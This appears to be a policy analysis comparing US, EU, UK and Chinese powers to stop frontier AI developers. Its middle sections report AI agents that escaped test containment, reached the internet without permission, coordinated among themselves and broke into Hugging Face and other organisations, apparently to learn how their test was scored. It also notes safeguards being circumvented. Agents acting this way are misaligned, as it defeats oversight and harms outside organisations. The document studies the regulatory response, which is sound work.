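*Release.* In China the company must file its chatbot and, under the temporary export rules, may have to register the release of the parameters. Uploading them to a public repository would place the model on the EU market. Because the model exceeds the threshold for systemic risk, the company would lose the exemptions for open models and need an EU representative, a risk assessment and a process for reporting incidents. Britain and the US federal government would require nothing specific to the model, although the US government's CAISI could download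 and test it. California's SB 53 doesn't limit its definition of a developer to American companies, but the state would struggle to collect a penalty from a company in Hangzhou.

*After release.* If the company ignored the AI Act, the Commission could fine it. Collecting the fine would be difficult if the company had no property or income in the EU, because Chinese courts would be unlikely to help. The company might also argue that it could not cooperate because the Commission is a foreign law enforcement body, and China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving such bodies data stored in China without official approval. Chinese law could therefore obstruct the EU much as American export controls could.

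The largest gap in oversight is before release. Only China has direct authority over the company while it trains and tests the model, but China's filing system does not require a check at that stage. Foreign governments can examine an open-weight model as thoroughly as they like once it is public, but by then nobody can withdraw it completely.

### Why a ban does not recall a download

A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on an ordinary portable drive and can be downloaded over a gigabit connection in a little over two hours. If the Commission ordered the developer to withdraw the model a week after release, copies could already be on thousands of computers inside and outside the EU. The developer wouldn't know where they were and couldn't switch them off.

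A ban can still reduce a model's use. Officials can press repositories to take down the files, tell cloud companies to stop hosting the model and forbid public bodies to buy products based on it. Running such a large model well also takes expensive servers, which are easier for officials to find than a portable drive holding the files. But legitimate businesses are more likely than criminals to obey the ban.

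The United States has tried a limited version of this against DeepSeek. KIberblick's *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", so an American firm could lose federal customers by building on the downloaded model, even if no data went to China. The order doesn't apply to the Defense Department or intelligence agencies, and it doesn't stop private companies from using DeepSeek. The homeland security secretary signed it on 24 July, but it did not appear in the Federal Register until 20 October.

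Withdrawing one country's model may also achieve little if another country's model can do the same. The June order against Anthropic followed a report that Amazon researchers had got round Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. When Anthropic tested other models, several of them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary, and the result applies only to the flaws in that report. But if the result is right, foreigners who lost access to Fable for 18 days could still have found those flaws with Kimi, which no American export order could have withdrawn.

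### Does the strictest large market set the world's practice?

Companies often find it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere than to make a different product for each country. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the EU's version of this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. In Bradford's account, it depends on five conditions: a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who can't easily move elsewhere, and a product that is costly to adapt for each market. Rules can also spread when one government copies another's law, which doesn't depend on what companies find convenient.

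The EU has about 450 million people, a strict law and customers who aren't going to move. The capacity of its regulator, the AI Office, is less certain because only some of the staff work on safety. The product meets the last condition only in part. No developer wants to train a separate frontier model for Europe, so a duty to test for biological risks or protect the parameters from theft will probably benefit people everywhere. But a developer can easily switch off a feature, add a filter or delay a launch in one region. The EU's rules on training and security should therefore spread further than its rules on what a chatbot may do.

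The evidence so far that EU rules change how developers behave worldwide is mixed. Most leading American developers have signed the EU's code of practice, and the safety frameworks they publish generally cover their models worldwide. But Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, two years before the code, which drew on such practices. It is therefore hard to tell how much the EU changed these companies' behaviour and how much it wrote down what they already did. A practice that developers adopted everywhere only after the EU required it would be stronger evidence. Public summaries of training data could be an example, but California has required similar disclosures since January 2026.

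Legislators borrow from each other. Like the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires some foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative. But Korea already had similar rules for foreign internet companies, so the idea may not have come from the AI Act.

The Fable shutdown complicates Bradford's argument. A US order about foreigners affected users worldwide within hours because Anthropic couldn't divide its service by nationality. This indivisibility helped the US because it had authority over the firm, and the size of the US market mattered little. Such an order can take a model away from everyone faster than the EU can persuade companies to adopt a common standard.

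### Leaving a market

A developer that dislikes a country's rules can keep its model out of that country. Google expanded its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU, where it launched two months later after discussions with the Irish data protection regulator. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next models that could handle images as well as text from the EU, blaming unpredictable European regulation. The licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, does not let people and companies based in the EU use the models directly, but they can use other companies' products built on them.

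All these decisions came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so other laws, mainly privacy laws, are a more likely cause. A study covered in Euronews' *Datenschutz bremst Einführung großer Sprachmodelle in Europa* (2026) also found that data protection rules slow the launch of large models in Europe. Weakening the AI Act might therefore do little to speed up releases.

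A developer that withdraws from a market loses sales and helps its rivals. A threat to leave Britain is more believable than a threat to leave the EU, because the British market is much smaller. A developer that gives its model away may lose very little by leaving, and Europeans can still download the files in breach of the licence.

Withdrawal also deprives the regulator of information. The AI Act's duties for models depend on where a company offers the model, so an American developer that really kept its model out of the EU would not have to give the Commission a risk report or tell it about serious incidents. A criminal in another country could still use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon.

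### American pressure on EU rules

A developer can also ask its own government for help. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft code of practice. The Commission published the code that July. In August President Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory and to restrict exports of American technology and chips to them. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the United States.

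The August threat and the visa ban were mainly about online platforms and digital taxes, and the Commission's powers over AI models still took effect on schedule. But officials deciding whether to fine an American developer now have to consider how Washington might retaliate. The threat over chips is especially serious because European developers and data centres depend on those chips. Europe could threaten to restrict exports too, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Dutch government decides on export licences for those machines, so the Commission would need its agreement to use them in defence of the AI Act.

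## How the four systems responded to the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several developers escaped their closed test environments, and some broke into other organisations' computers. The four governments' rules are mostly weakest at the testing stage, before a model's release, so the break-ins are a hard test of all four systems.

### What happened

The most serious case began when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Agents running on the models reached the internet without permission and, between 11 and 13 July, got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Hugging Face said the intruders had reached five customer datasets, according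 to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, which let them read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but could redact their report. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled earlier warnings, the question most relevant to a regulator.

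Other developers had similar accidents. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In August Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got past a test environment at Britain's AISI. On 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems after guessing credentials it treated as part of the test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

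### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI says in its technical report that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They closed the routes they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

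The staff leading the July response did not understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI had feedback, but it had not informed the decision-makers' understanding of what the agents were doing. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face. The company says one of its own security alerts started the investigation on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only after someone notified the FBI. California's lawyers say the company claims to have learned from Hugging Face, which had announced an intrusion on 16 July. In any case, OpenAI seems to have taken about a week to realise what its agents had done. It disclosed its role on 21 July.

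### The federal response

Two days later the White House was "monitoring" the incident, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. On 31 July Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI seeking to understand the limits of companies' safeguards and how to make test environments more secure. Two other members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). By early August members of both parties were criticising the administration's limited response, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue*.

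In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to get two Anthropic models off the market over a weakness in their safeguards. It announced no similar order against OpenAI, whose agents had broken into another company. Export controls would have suited that case poorly because they restrict who may receive a technology. Applying them to a research model that only OpenAI's staff used would have kept foreign employees away from it but let Americans continue the same test.

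The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, largely punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that lawyers and legislators were still debating in October whether this law, consumer protection rules or new legislation should apply.

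### California's suit

By 21 August, fifteen US state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its evidence about the attack, which they said showed "an imminent risk of substantial harm" (Gravestein 2026, in *The great misalignment*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53, its frontier AI law. The older laws suit the case better in some ways, because they let a judge order a company to change how it works, whereas SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report information. A public nuisance is an interference with a right that a community shares, such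 as the right to clean air in a neighbourhood. A California appeals court had already extended the idea in 2017, when it held paint companies responsible for lead paint in old houses.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He also accuses it of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua.

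OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The other developers' disclosures support his first point, but if every major laboratory knew of the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The decision not to stop the test in June also helps Bonta, although no court has yet ruled on these issues.

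The penalties could be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities he has sued. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count differently, for instance by the number of customers misled, and reach a much larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The most important remedy for future tests, though, would be a binding order on how OpenAI contains and monitors its models.

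### The European Commission's inquiries

The Commission's power to enforce the AI Act against model developers began on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. The Commission sent its first information requests on 24 August to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Euronews made the requests public on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor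 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Officials were still assessing the replies in early December. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January.

Four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. It had already acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report an incident in May, in which models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public code repository. Soares says the AI Act required OpenAI to report it, which suggests that the Commission thinks the Act covers at least some accidents in testing.

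Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that restricting a model's sale would prevent the next accident, because a company can say it has fixed the problem or moved to a different model. He suggests regulators could restrict models' internet access until developers solve their safety problems.

### The AI Act's research exemption

The Commission may first have to establish that the AI Act applies. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and other EU laws still apply to the excluded work. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

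Lawyers who think the break-ins fall outside the Act can rely on the plain meaning of these provisions. OpenAI was testing, and it calls the model that did most of the damage an internal prototype it never meant to release. The exception for testing in real-world conditions probably doesn't help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI *system* for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI intended its agents to stay inside one. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

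The opposing argument relies on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. If the duty began only at release, the word "development" would add little. The Commission told Soares that the obligations run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this reading, OpenAI would have breached this duty by failing to anticipate and prevent the escape. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

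The argument that the EU AI Act covered the tests is strongest for models that customers could already use. In June OpenAI had agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. If the model was on the EU market by July, the tests no longer took place "before" market release, and OpenAI's risk assessment should have covered them. It is much harder to argue that the Act covered the research prototype, because Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models and the Act's definition of those models excludes prototypes.

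OpenAI could also argue that the attack happened before the Commission could fine it. Its duties under Article 55 began in August 2025, but the article on fines took effect only on 2 August 2026. The Commission could answer that an inadequate risk assessment is a continuing breach if the company hadn't corrected it by then. The Commission seems to have a reasonable case about OpenAI's risk management and a weak one about the prototype, and the EU's courts may have to decide both.

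### Britain's statement to Parliament

On 7 September Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made a written statement to Parliament (HCWS314). That month he was warning members about AI agents that act on their own. A ministerial statement does not impose any duty on developers. His October measures dealt mostly with protecting possible targets and preparing for emergencies.

British officials had seen the problem at first hand. The Straits Times mentions that Kimi K3 got past AISI's own test environment in August. The case is evidence that the problem isn't confined to American developers, and that even a specialist government tester can fail to contain a model. Any law that gives AISI access to more dangerous models should therefore set containment standards for AISI.

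If OpenAI's agents had broken into a British company, the police would have faced much the same difficulty as American prosecutors. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to people who know they lack permission to enter a computer, and an engineer who believed the agents were isolated would not have known that the agents were entering the company's computers.

### China's response

Chinese officials' clearest public comment came on 13 September. According to The Straits Times, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that leading American models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the computer systems that China's essential services depend on. He called for stronger AI security. In August a foreign ministry official had told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law, but gave no date.

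China published its third AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, but it is voluntary, and work on it had probably started before July. The planning ministry's November announcement on incident reporting was only a plan. By early December China had announced no binding rule on how developers must contain models during tests. Officials had also taken no public action over Kimi K3's escape, although the CAC was reportedly examining Moonshot over its handling of users' queries.

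The attack also gave Chinese developers an argument for open-weight models. Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work.

### The same accident in China

A Chinese developer could easily have a similar accident. If its research agents left a test in Hangzhou and broke into a model-sharing platform in Beijing, the rules written for AI would contribute little:

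| Rule | Would it apply? |
|---|---|
| Generative AI filing and security standard | No, because the company has not offered the model to the public |
| Agent guidelines and third safety framework | Only as guidance |
| Cybersecurity Law | Yes, to both companies' duties to protect their networks |
| Cybersecurity incident reporting | Yes, if the harm was serious enough |
| Rules on software vulnerabilities | Yes, for the makers of the flawed software |
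| Criminal law on hacking | Doubtful, because the offence requires intent |

The platform would probably have to report the attack within hours. The developer would also have to report it if the agents had seriously damaged its own network, as they did at OpenAI. The CAC might therefore hear of the attack sooner than the European Commission. But the forms are for network incidents, so an official could learn which servers had failed without learning that the attacker was an AI model or that it had ignored its instructions. Software makers must report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days, but that report would also describe the flaw rather than the model.

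Once Chinese officials understood what had happened, they could quickly summon the developer's managers and tell them to stop testing, and the company would have strong reasons to obey. The public might hear nothing about it. If the victim were a company in Germany, Chinese officials would have less reason to act, and the developer might need their approval before giving German investigators any data stored in China.

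### Response times

The table shows the number of days from 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its role, to each government's first known official act, defined broadly to include letters, statements and articles by ministers.

| Government | First official act | Days | Missing element |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | House subcommittee leaders' letter, 31 July | 10 | Constraint |
| United States, states | Fifteen attorneys general's letter, by 21 August | At most 31 | Feedback |
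| European Union | General information requests, 24 August | 34 | Feedback |
| United Kingdom | Written statement, 7 September | 48 | Actuator |
| China | State security minister's article, 13 September | 54 | Constraint |

The order changes if only formal demands to a developer about the break-ins count. California's subpoena came after 71 days and its suit after 118. The Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were public after 85 days. The federal executive, Britain and China made no publicly known demands of this kind. Britain and China had less reason to make them, since OpenAI and Hugging Face are both outside their territory.

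US federal officials heard of the attack early and had shown in June that they could stop a model, but no federal rule required OpenAI to contain one during a test. China's government has even more ways to stop a company, but it also has no binding limit on internal tests. California and the Commission had laws they could try to use, but both had to ask the developer what had happened. If the EU's courts accept the research exemption, the Commission will also have no binding limit on internal tests to enforce. Britain had AISI's expertise but no legal means of acting on it.

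Even a ten-day response was too slow to protect Hugging Face, because the attack lasted about two and a half days and ended before OpenAI noticed it. A regulator could have prevented the attack only if it had heard about the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and had the power to overrule the staff who let the test continue.

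## Which regulators can make a developer stop

An official who had heard about OpenAI's June alert in time would still have needed the power to stop the test. The table shows whether each jurisdiction's strongest power to intervene is binding, when it applies, how quickly it works, whom it covers and whether anyone has used it.

| | Strongest actuator | Binding? | Stage | Speed | Reach | Used on a frontier model? |
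|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | Export-control letter | Yes, though lawyers dispute its legal basis | Whenever foreigners have access | Hours | American developers, but not published parameters | Yes, on two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
| US, states | Court order that an attorney general requests | Yes, once a judge grants it | Any | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | Developers doing business in the state | California has asked for one against OpenAI |
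| European Union | Measure restricting or withdrawing a model | Yes, on pain of a fine | From release; lawyers dispute anything earlier | Untested, probably weeks or months | Models on the EU market | No |
| United Kingdom | Data protection order | Yes, but only for misuse of personal data | Any that involves personal data | Weeks or months | Companies handling British residents' data | No known case |
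| China | Private instruction to managers | In practice | Any | Probably a day | Chinese developers, and some companies with Chinese roots | No known case over a dangerous ability |

Chinese regulators' best-documented power is to refuse a developer's filing. Their power to instruct a developer privately is stronger because it can cover models that are never released to the public.

### Stopping a model within a week

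If a government learns that a model can break into well-defended networks and wants it halted within a week, its options depend on what the developer is doing with the model.

#### During training

In China, an official could probably get a developer to pause a training run the same day with a private telephone call. A court would be unlikely to intervene, because Chinese law lets companies sue government agencies but not the Communist Party, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) acts for both.

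American federal officials would have to improvise a way to stop a developer. They could use export law to keep the model's parameters from foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers parameters the best fit for export law, but warns that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. American staff could also continue training the model. The president could try to order a halt under the Defense Production Act, but lawyers disagree about how far the act reaches, and a judge could suspend the order within days.

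A state attorney general could ask a judge for an emergency order, for example under public nuisance law. The judge would want evidence of imminent harm, which is hard to produce about a model nobody outside the company has seen. The European Commission's powers to restrict and withdraw models apply to their availability on the market, and British ministers could only ask a developer to stop. No government is publicly known to have ordered a developer to halt a training run.

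#### During internal deployment

The June order against Anthropic is the nearest precedent, because it covered the company's own foreign employees. But CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that Anthropic complied by shutting the models down for everyone, which the Commerce Department hadn't ordered. A developer knows its employees' nationalities, even if it can't check its customers', so it could obey a similar order by locking out foreign staff while American staff kept using the model.

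The Commission would first have to establish that the internal use falls under the AI Act. The developer could then challenge any order in the EU's General Court, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the judges suspended it. Chinese officials would again have to rely on an instruction, since the filing rules don't apply. None of the four governments is known to have stopped all internal use of a model.

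#### At release

Chinese officials can block the release of a public chatbot by leaving its filing undecided. The company could in principle sue, but it will need approval from the same regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), for its next model. The CAC doesn't publish refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever refused a model over a dangerous ability.

The US government has stopped a release, three days after the launch. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. The Miami Herald reported that it threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed.

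The order's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a regulation on military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. The department also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither clearly covers someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer, because that person never receives the model's parameters or source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

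A developer would have difficulty getting a court to rule on an export-control decision. The U.S. Code exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A developer can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that the law doesn't cover access through the cloud. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which left a court with little to decide.

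The European Commission can order interim measures under its procedure for AI models, but it has never done so, and doing so within a week would be very fast. It has long had a similar power in competition cases. In 2019, it took almost four months after opening a case against the chipmaker Broadcom to order the company to stop applying certain contract terms. Britain has no general power to block a model's release. A US state would need a judge's approval to block one.

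#### After the parameters are public

No order could affect the copies people had already downloaded. The Commission could still order the developer to withdraw the model, Chinese officials could have the files removed from Chinese websites, and the US government could stop its own agencies from buying products based on the model.

American export law worked fastest at release, but it is weak once a model's parameters are public. According to Harvard Law Review, the rules exempt software that is already widely available, partly to protect free access to information. A developer could also raise a free speech defence in court. A developer that expects an order therefore has an incentive to publish the parameters first and avoid most of the order's effect. No government is publicly known to have ordered the recall of an open-weight frontier model.

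### The argument that China has the stronger actuators

The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, says the Chinese government has a veto over the AI products its citizens can use. A fuller argument for China's power over developers is that its officials can refuse a release and direct companies without a statute, and rarely have to answer to a court. If all this is true, they should be able to stop a developer whenever they choose.

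China's veto covers only services offered to the Chinese public. A company can use a model internally or sell access abroad without a filing, so officials have no formal veto while only the developer has the model. China's draft export rules would give open-weight releases automatic licences, which would leave officials little power to stop a release that cannot be recalled.

Chinese officials could use private instructions to fill these gaps. The best evidence that such instructions work comes from the campaign against internet platforms, when officials wanted to restrain companies whose financial and social power worried them. Stopping a frontier developer, by contrast, would reduce growth and perhaps weaken China's position against the United States. Local governments that have invested in developers would also lose money. Officials took no public action over Kimi K3's escape in August,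 and there is no public record of them stopping a model to prevent a catastrophe.

Chinese regulators seem to face few challenges in court. Alibaba and Didi, for example, both accepted very large fines without suing. American regulators have some of the same freedom, since export controls also largely escape judicial review. Moloney (2025) makes a similar criticism of the Commerce Department's listing of restricted foreign companies, a process that often involves long delays and little transparency.

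China could probably stop one of its own developers earlier and faster than any other government could, if its leaders wanted to. The platform campaign is poor evidence that they would want to. Officials may hesitate most over the dangerous models, because those are also likely to be the most valuable.

### Do Western governments only observe?

Until June 2026, the US federal government arguably did little more than monitor its frontier developers. It then made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a third. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that an officially voluntary programme had become compulsory approval in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argued much the same in August.

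The administration sent a letter to one company and made a request to another, but it never set up a general permit system that a court could strike down. An article in Just Security, a legal journal, argues that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits without a law behind it, and that may be right. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that the June executive order created the kind of benchmark a licensing system would need.

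An export order may not stop a model completely. If developers start checking customers' passports, they could obey the next order by blocking only foreigners, and more than 300 million Americans, including criminals, could still use the model. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that export controls rely on physical chokepoints, such as a warehouse that inspectors can visit, and that a cloud service has none.

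No administration is known to have used the Defense Production Act to stop a model. The European Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old. The law allows it to do more than observe, but so far it has only asked for information. The claim about Western governments is therefore out of date for the United States, wrong about EU law, and still fairly accurate for the United Kingdom.

### Severe powers and routine ones

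A company deciding whether to cut a safety test will consider how likely the regulator is to act as well as how much it could lose. Suppose that skipping the test saves $5 million. One regulator can force the company to withdraw its model, at a cost of $2 billion, but is so reluctant that it would do this in only one case in a thousand. Another can only delay the launch, at a cost of $10 million, but does so in eight cases out of ten. The expected costs are:

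0.001 × $2 billion = $2 million

0.8 × $10 million = $8 million

The company would skip the test under the first regulator and run it under the second. A real company wouldn't know these probabilities, and it might fear a ruinous loss out of proportion to its probability. But a regulator that uses a modest power every week gives companies a much better idea of what to expect.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes bank supervisors who can begin with a letter, move on to orders and eventually take away a bank's licence. They use the milder measures far more often than the strongest one, and the milder measures work because bankers believe that the supervisor will escalate if necessary. Switzerland's supervisor used many of its powers on Credit Suisse over several years but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

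Of the four, China comes closest to routine control, because officials can send back an application under its filing system without creating a crisis. But they use the system mainly to control content. The EU can also act in steps, from requesting information to having a model withdrawn, but it is still at the first step. The United States started close to the last of these steps. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, says that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness in Fable or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. The only further step officials had ready was to cut off every foreign user.

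Even so, the severe power changed companies' behaviour. Anthropic promised the government more access to models before release, according to GovCon Wire, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 within two weeks of the order. A severe power can influence companies that have just seen it used, but the effect may fade if officials don't use it again. Other companies can learn nothing from an order with no clear standard except that they should stay on good terms with the White House.

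### What predictability and judicial review add

The two sides still disagree about the facts behind the June order. Sacks described the weakness in Fable as a route to a working cyberweapon. Anthropic considered the flaws it had seen minor and said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. A published standard and a hearing would allow outsiders to form a view about who was right.

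A hearing might also have shown who had assessed the risk. Members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the required consultation and public notice procedure for emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the department's export-control chief, told Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the model's risks. When members pressed him on whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he said assessment was a job for another part of the department and named CAISI (S&P Global).

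Predictable rules help companies comply, because a developer that knows the limit can test against it before spending money on a launch. Some technology executives apparently wanted such rules back by late June. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) relays a Politico report that some in the industry were longing for regulation like President Biden's. The drawback is that a company can also design its model to pass a known test or keep just below a known threshold.

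Judicial review can correct mistakes and make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised that suspicion here. But review takes time, may force officials to reveal secret evidence, and lets a judge with no technical training suspend a necessary order. For an emergency, the best compromise is probably an order that takes effect at once and lapses after a week or two unless a court confirms it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar for supervisors inside AI companies: a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal. None of the four governments has a procedure like this for frontier models.

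### Attempts to score national systems

Few of the methods researchers use to compare countries' AI policies measure the power to stop a developer. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025) counted how often particular subjects came up in policy documents from 2017 to 2024. Binding legislation made up 37.9% of the mentions of regulatory approaches in China's documents, and the paper describes China's model as one of binding legislation and central planning. But a government can mention binding law often without applying it to a frontier model.

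In August 2026, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, proposed a more careful method. It covers China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU. Assessors first list a government's official laws, strategies and guidance up to a fixed date. They then judge them on 25 criteria in five categories:

- AI risk and safety
- Effectiveness and feasibility
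- Comprehensiveness and scope
- Rights and protection of users
- Social and economic effects, including innovation

Each criterion has several parts, which assessors score from 1 (a search finds no relevant provision) to 5 (the documents specify the provision in detail). If there is too little evidence to decide, they leave the part unscored instead of giving it a 1. The categories count equally unless assessors declare other weights in advance.

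Prabhakar and colleagues haven't published complete scores for any of the eight. They give three example scores, all for legal force. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI law would each get 5, and Singapore's voluntary framework would get 2. They stress that a high score doesn't show that anyone enforces the rule.

The framework is also too broad to settle which government can stop a developer. The criteria closest to that question are enforceability, one of six in its category, and human oversight and intervention, one of five. Together they make up about 7% of the total:

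(1/5 × 1/6) + (1/5 × 1/5) ≈ 0.07

A government with no way to stop a model could therefore still get a high total. Assessors also leave out state and provincial law by default, so California's SB 53 would normally be missing from the American score. Private instructions in China wouldn't appear in the documents. The method would help find gaps in published policy, but it would tend to underestimate governments that act by telephone or confidential letter.

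*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) puts three questions to anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI. It does not rank countries. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for letting it go ahead? Who outside checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it? By the paper's standard, an adequate answer must include a named person, a date, a number, and either a stop that someone has used or tested or an admission that nobody has done so. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, which gives them an interest in the approach.

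If a power to stop a developer is unproven until it has been tested, only the US federal government has shown that it can take a leading frontier model out of public use. Howard Lutnick signed the order on 12 June, and the public went without Anthropic's Fable for 18 days. The US does much worse on independent review, because no outside body checked the decision before Anthropic had to obey it.
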